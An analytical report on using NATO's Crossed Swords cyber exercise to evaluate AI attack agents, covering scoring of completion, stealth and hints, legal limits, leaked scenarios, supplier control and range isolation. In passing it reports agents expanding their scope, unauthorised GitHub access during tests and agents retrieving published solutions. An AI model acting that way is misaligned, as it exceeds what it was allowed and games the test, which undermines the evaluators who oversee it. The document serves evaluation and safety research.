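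The comparisons won't always show how much each part contributed. If an agent succeeds only when it has both a certain tool and a hint about how to use it, removing either one reduces its success to zero, so each appears to deserve all the credit. Evaluators should then report the results for each combination. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with Codex but most models with different connecting software, so GPT-5.5's score is partly due to Codex.

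### Real industrial equipment

If a test used real controllers, an agent would have to learn what a device does without damaging it. The published Crossed Swords targets are a good starting list, but evaluators would have to add the working physical processes, safety systems and human operators that the descriptions mostly lack. The equipment would also need a way to reset without a technician and a physical limit that prevents dangerous movement whatever the agent commands.

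Hardware is expensive to duplicate, which is a serious problem for a test that has to be run many times. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a hundred runs on one set of controllers would take 64 days, even if nothing broke and resetting took no time.

As a compromise, evaluators could use cheaper simulated equipment for most runs and real equipment for a few. If agents succeed about equally often on both, and fail for similar reasons, the simulation is probably good enough. If they do much worse on the real equipment, the simulation overstates their abilities. The real equipment should also have some unpublished flaws, because a model's training data may include public ones, such as those in the Crossed Swords power grid terminal.

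### Legal limits on what may be attacked

Blumbergs and colleagues required the red team to act lawfully for the mission to succeed. An AI test could likewise put some systems off-limits, such as a hospital on the same power grid or a server in neutral Revalia. Evaluators would learn whether the agent follows its orders when the forbidden route is easier. They have some reason to worry that it won't, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed agents expanding the scope of their work.

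Software can check whether an agent entered a forbidden network, but not whether an attack was proportionate. Evaluators would therefore have to turn some of the law into explicit rules and leave the rest to human lawyers. The digital emblem that the 2025 organisers used would be easy to include, since software can check whether an agent left marked computers alone.

Criminals will not give their agents legal limits, so evaluators can learn little from an agent's obedience about how dangerous the model would be if stolen or misused. They should therefore measure ability without the limits and obedience with them. If an agent reaches a target by a forbidden route, they should record both that it reached the target and that it broke the limits. The obedience results are most useful to armies and security companies that plan to use agents themselves, and to evaluators who need an agent to stay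 on their range.

### How two agents can swap places

In a hypothetical test with ten objectives, agent A reaches eight but sets off an alert as it completes its second, while agent B reaches five and sets off none. We can see the effect of a response by assuming that A completes one objective an hour and that defenders who act on the alert shut it out completely.

| What the defenders do | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
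|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alert | 8 | 5 | A |
| Shut A out at once | 2 | 5 | B |
| Shut A out after three hours | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Shut A out after five hours | 7 | 5 | A |

A is the more dangerous agent for a company that reads its alerts the next morning, and B for a company with a security team on duty. If the defenders act immediately on some alerts and miss others, A's average result is

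8 − 6q

where q is the chance that they shut it out at once. A is ahead on average only if q is below one half.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same ranges with and without AI defenders, and the defenders' effect differed between networks. On a military-style network, the attacker compromised all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On an office-style network, it compromised 45% fewer machines with a defender and took about three times as long. The defenders could strengthen the systems as well as respond to attacks, so their responses alone don't explain the attacker's worse results.

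Early detection may also achieve nothing. On the office-style network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did. But it failed to change the login details and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an attack would have ended at the first alert in an undefended run, and can find out only by running the test with defenders.

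Suppose A also needed three hints and B needed none. The evaluators could try to combine the results into one score by taking off points for alerts and hints.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives reached | 8 | 5 |
| Objectives reached by the first alert | 2 | 5, with no alert |
| Alerts | 1 | 0 |
| Hints received | 3 | 0 |
| Score, taking off 2 per alert and 1 per hint | 3 | 5 |
| Score, taking off 1 per alert and 0.5 per hint | 5.5 | 5 |

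B wins with the first set of deductions and A with the second, though the agents' actions are the same in both cases. Nobody has a good reason to prefer one set over the other. The evaluators should report completion, detection and help received separately, so that readers can apply the results to their own situation. A company with no night staff can look mainly at completion. A developer who wants to know what a model can do alone should ignore, or at least discount, whatever the agent achieved after its first hint.

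Parts of this scorecard already exist. Balassone and colleagues separate outcome from stealth, *StealthBench* reports stealth failures alongside task success, and Liu and colleagues vary the help an agent gets. Combining outcome, stealth and help in one scorecard is an inference from Crossed Swords, where all three affect the result but the organisers publish almost none of them.

### Obstacles to using the exercise itself

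Entering an agent in the exercise and recording how far it gets would be a poor way to measure its ability, because Crossed Swords takes place only once a year. AI models change much faster, as AISI's results between April and November 2026 show, so a result from one edition would probably describe an obsolete model by the next.

The organisers also never repeat an edition exactly. The study of automated defenders used a repeatable range, so it could collect 134 runs, about 30 for each type of defender, and change one thing at a time, such as the attacker's strategy or which machines were present. With 15 successes in 30 runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 31% to 69%, which is wide but far more informative than one attempt a year.

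People set the pace of the exercise. A commander discusses a plan with lawyers, and a member of the blue team reads each deceptive email and decides whether it works. An agent could send hundreds of emails while that person reads one. In the six-hour contests that Balassone and colleagues ran between AI attackers and defenders, the attacks on the office-style network reached their final outcome within two to three hours. An agent at that speed would spend much of Crossed Swords waiting for people, or would finish before the scenario's later events had begun. Slowing the agent down would make the exercise workable but hide its speed, which is one of its main advantages.

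Some of the work is physical, and an AI agent can't enter a building, seize a laptop or capture an enemy courier. Test organisers could preserve the forensic task by giving the agent the laptop's contents at a fixed time, but they would have to count this as help and give it to every agent in the same form.

Secrecy would limit both what participants try and what anyone can publish. Countries may not want a detailed record of how their own teams attack, even if it would be very useful for comparison with AI. Outside researchers can check an AI result only if they know what was on the range and what help the agent received. Janes reports that NATO has accredited Cyber Range 14, the Tallinn facility that has hosted parts of the exercise, to the level of NATO Secret. This doesn't make every exercise there secret, and the 2025 documents were unclassified.

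The cost per attempt is also very high. The organisers haven't published a budget, but more than 250 people took part in the five-day active phase of the 2026 edition, which is over 1,250 working days for a single attempt. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used $168 of tokens. That excludes the cost of building the range, but AISI could reuse the range the next day.

#### Leaked scenarios

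An agent may do well because it has already seen details of the exercise. Blumbergs and colleagues published the 2019 targets and their equipment, and the developers of the monitoring system put its source code online. Both may be in the training data of current models. An agent wouldn't learn the passwords of a new range from them, but it could learn which equipment to expect and how the organisers watch for attackers.

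Leaks can also happen during a test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that agents retrieved published write-ups of other people's solutions. Liu and colleagues have released all their tasks, which lets others check their results but makes the tasks less reliable for testing future models. Evaluators can check for memorization by building a new version of equal difficulty with different names, routes and flaws. If a model does much better on the old version, it is probably relying on memorized solutions.

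#### Dependence on AI suppliers

The leading models run on their suppliers' computers, under the suppliers' rules. OpenAI says it wants to get advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly while keeping its safeguards, its monitoring and its ability to intervene. A press release in Pipeline describes Daybreak Red, the red-teaming part of the company's programme, as closely governed work. The conditions can include identity checks and a defined scope for the testing. These precautions are sensible, but a military exercise that used such a model would depend on a company that can observe the attacks and may be able to stop them.

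Refusals also complicate the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 of the runs by Liu and colleagues, who left those runs out. Evaluators should report the number of refusals next to the success rate, because an attacker using the model would have counted them as failures.

The alternative is to run an openly available model on the organisers' own server, as Dall and Hladky did for planning in 2025. No supplier can then see the work or change the model halfway through, but the attacker may be much weaker. On a practice network of 15 machines, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues captured 52% of the 27 hidden flags with a leading model, but only one flag with a smaller model designed to run on a customer's own computers. Open models vary greatly in size and ability, so some might do better.

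#### Connections to the outside

An isolated range is safer for testing agents than one connected to outside networks. Before 2019, the Crossed Swords organisers connected some mobile base stations to an operator's real network. In May 2026, the red team in another exercise at Cyber Range 14 attacked simulated power and rail networks from several places across Tallinn, according to the State of Maryland. Human attackers can learn the limits of the exercise and face punishment for crossing them. An agent may treat any system it can reach as part of the task, and AISI has disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub during its tests.

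The organisers would have to remove or simulate outside links before they let an agent act freely. A model that runs on its supplier's computers would still need at least one outside connection, which should carry only the model's messages and be constantly monitored. People should also be able to stop the agent without using any system it can reach. These measures would make the exercise somewhat less realistic, particularly the mobile network, but a mistake on that network could affect real customers.

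### Three ways to use Crossed Swords

Evaluators could add agents to the live exercise, test them on a frozen copy of its range, or build a new range from the same design. No source compares these options, so the following assessment is an inference from the evidence above.

| | Live exercise | Frozen copy | Design only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it suits best | How well do people use and supervise agents? | How do agents compare with a trained human team? | What can an agent do alone? |
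| Number of attempts | One edition a year | Many, if everything can be reset | Many |
| Human comparison | Mixed up with the agents' work | One team, which received help | Evaluators have to recruit people |
| Main weakness | Nobody can tell who achieved what | It ages and may leak | It may lose the pressure and oddity of the original |

The live exercise already includes agents, and it is the only option in which real officers and lawyers have to decide what an agent may do. The organisers could learn more from it if they gave agents to half the sub-teams on the first day and to the other half on the second, and recorded every approval, correction and hint. With so few sub-teams, this would give only weak evidence of how much the agents helped, but it would provide good examples of where supervision broke down.

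A more ambitious option is to test agents on a frozen copy of the exercise. At the end of an edition, the engineers would save the virtual machines and the settings of the physical equipment. They would replace the blue team's decisions with fixed rules and let agents attack the copy many times. The main advantage would be the chance to compare agents with humans, which AISI has not announced for Zero Energy. The comparison would be useful only if the organisers had recorded the trainees' times, hints and alerts, and even then it would be between an unaided agent and fifty people with instructors.

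The copy would also become easier to attack over time. A flaw that nobody knew about in November may be in public databases by the following summer and then in the training data of later models, which could score higher without being better attackers. It would therefore be best to test all the leading models together in the first few weeks after the exercise. The organisers would need permission from the equipment suppliers and from countries that may not want their teams compared with a machine.

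Borrowing only the design avoids most of these problems. Evaluators can build a private range, reset it whenever they like, and add the working power grid and responding defenders that Crossed Swords seems to lack. This is the best of the three options for measuring what an agent can do alone, and evaluators can start before NATO countries agree on what to release. But they may keep the features that are easy to score, such as decoys and alerts, and drop the harder ones, such as legal judgement and effects on a physical process. Crossed Swords organisers could help prevent this by reviewing the range before its first use, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did for Zero Energy. They could do this without disclosing any country's tools.
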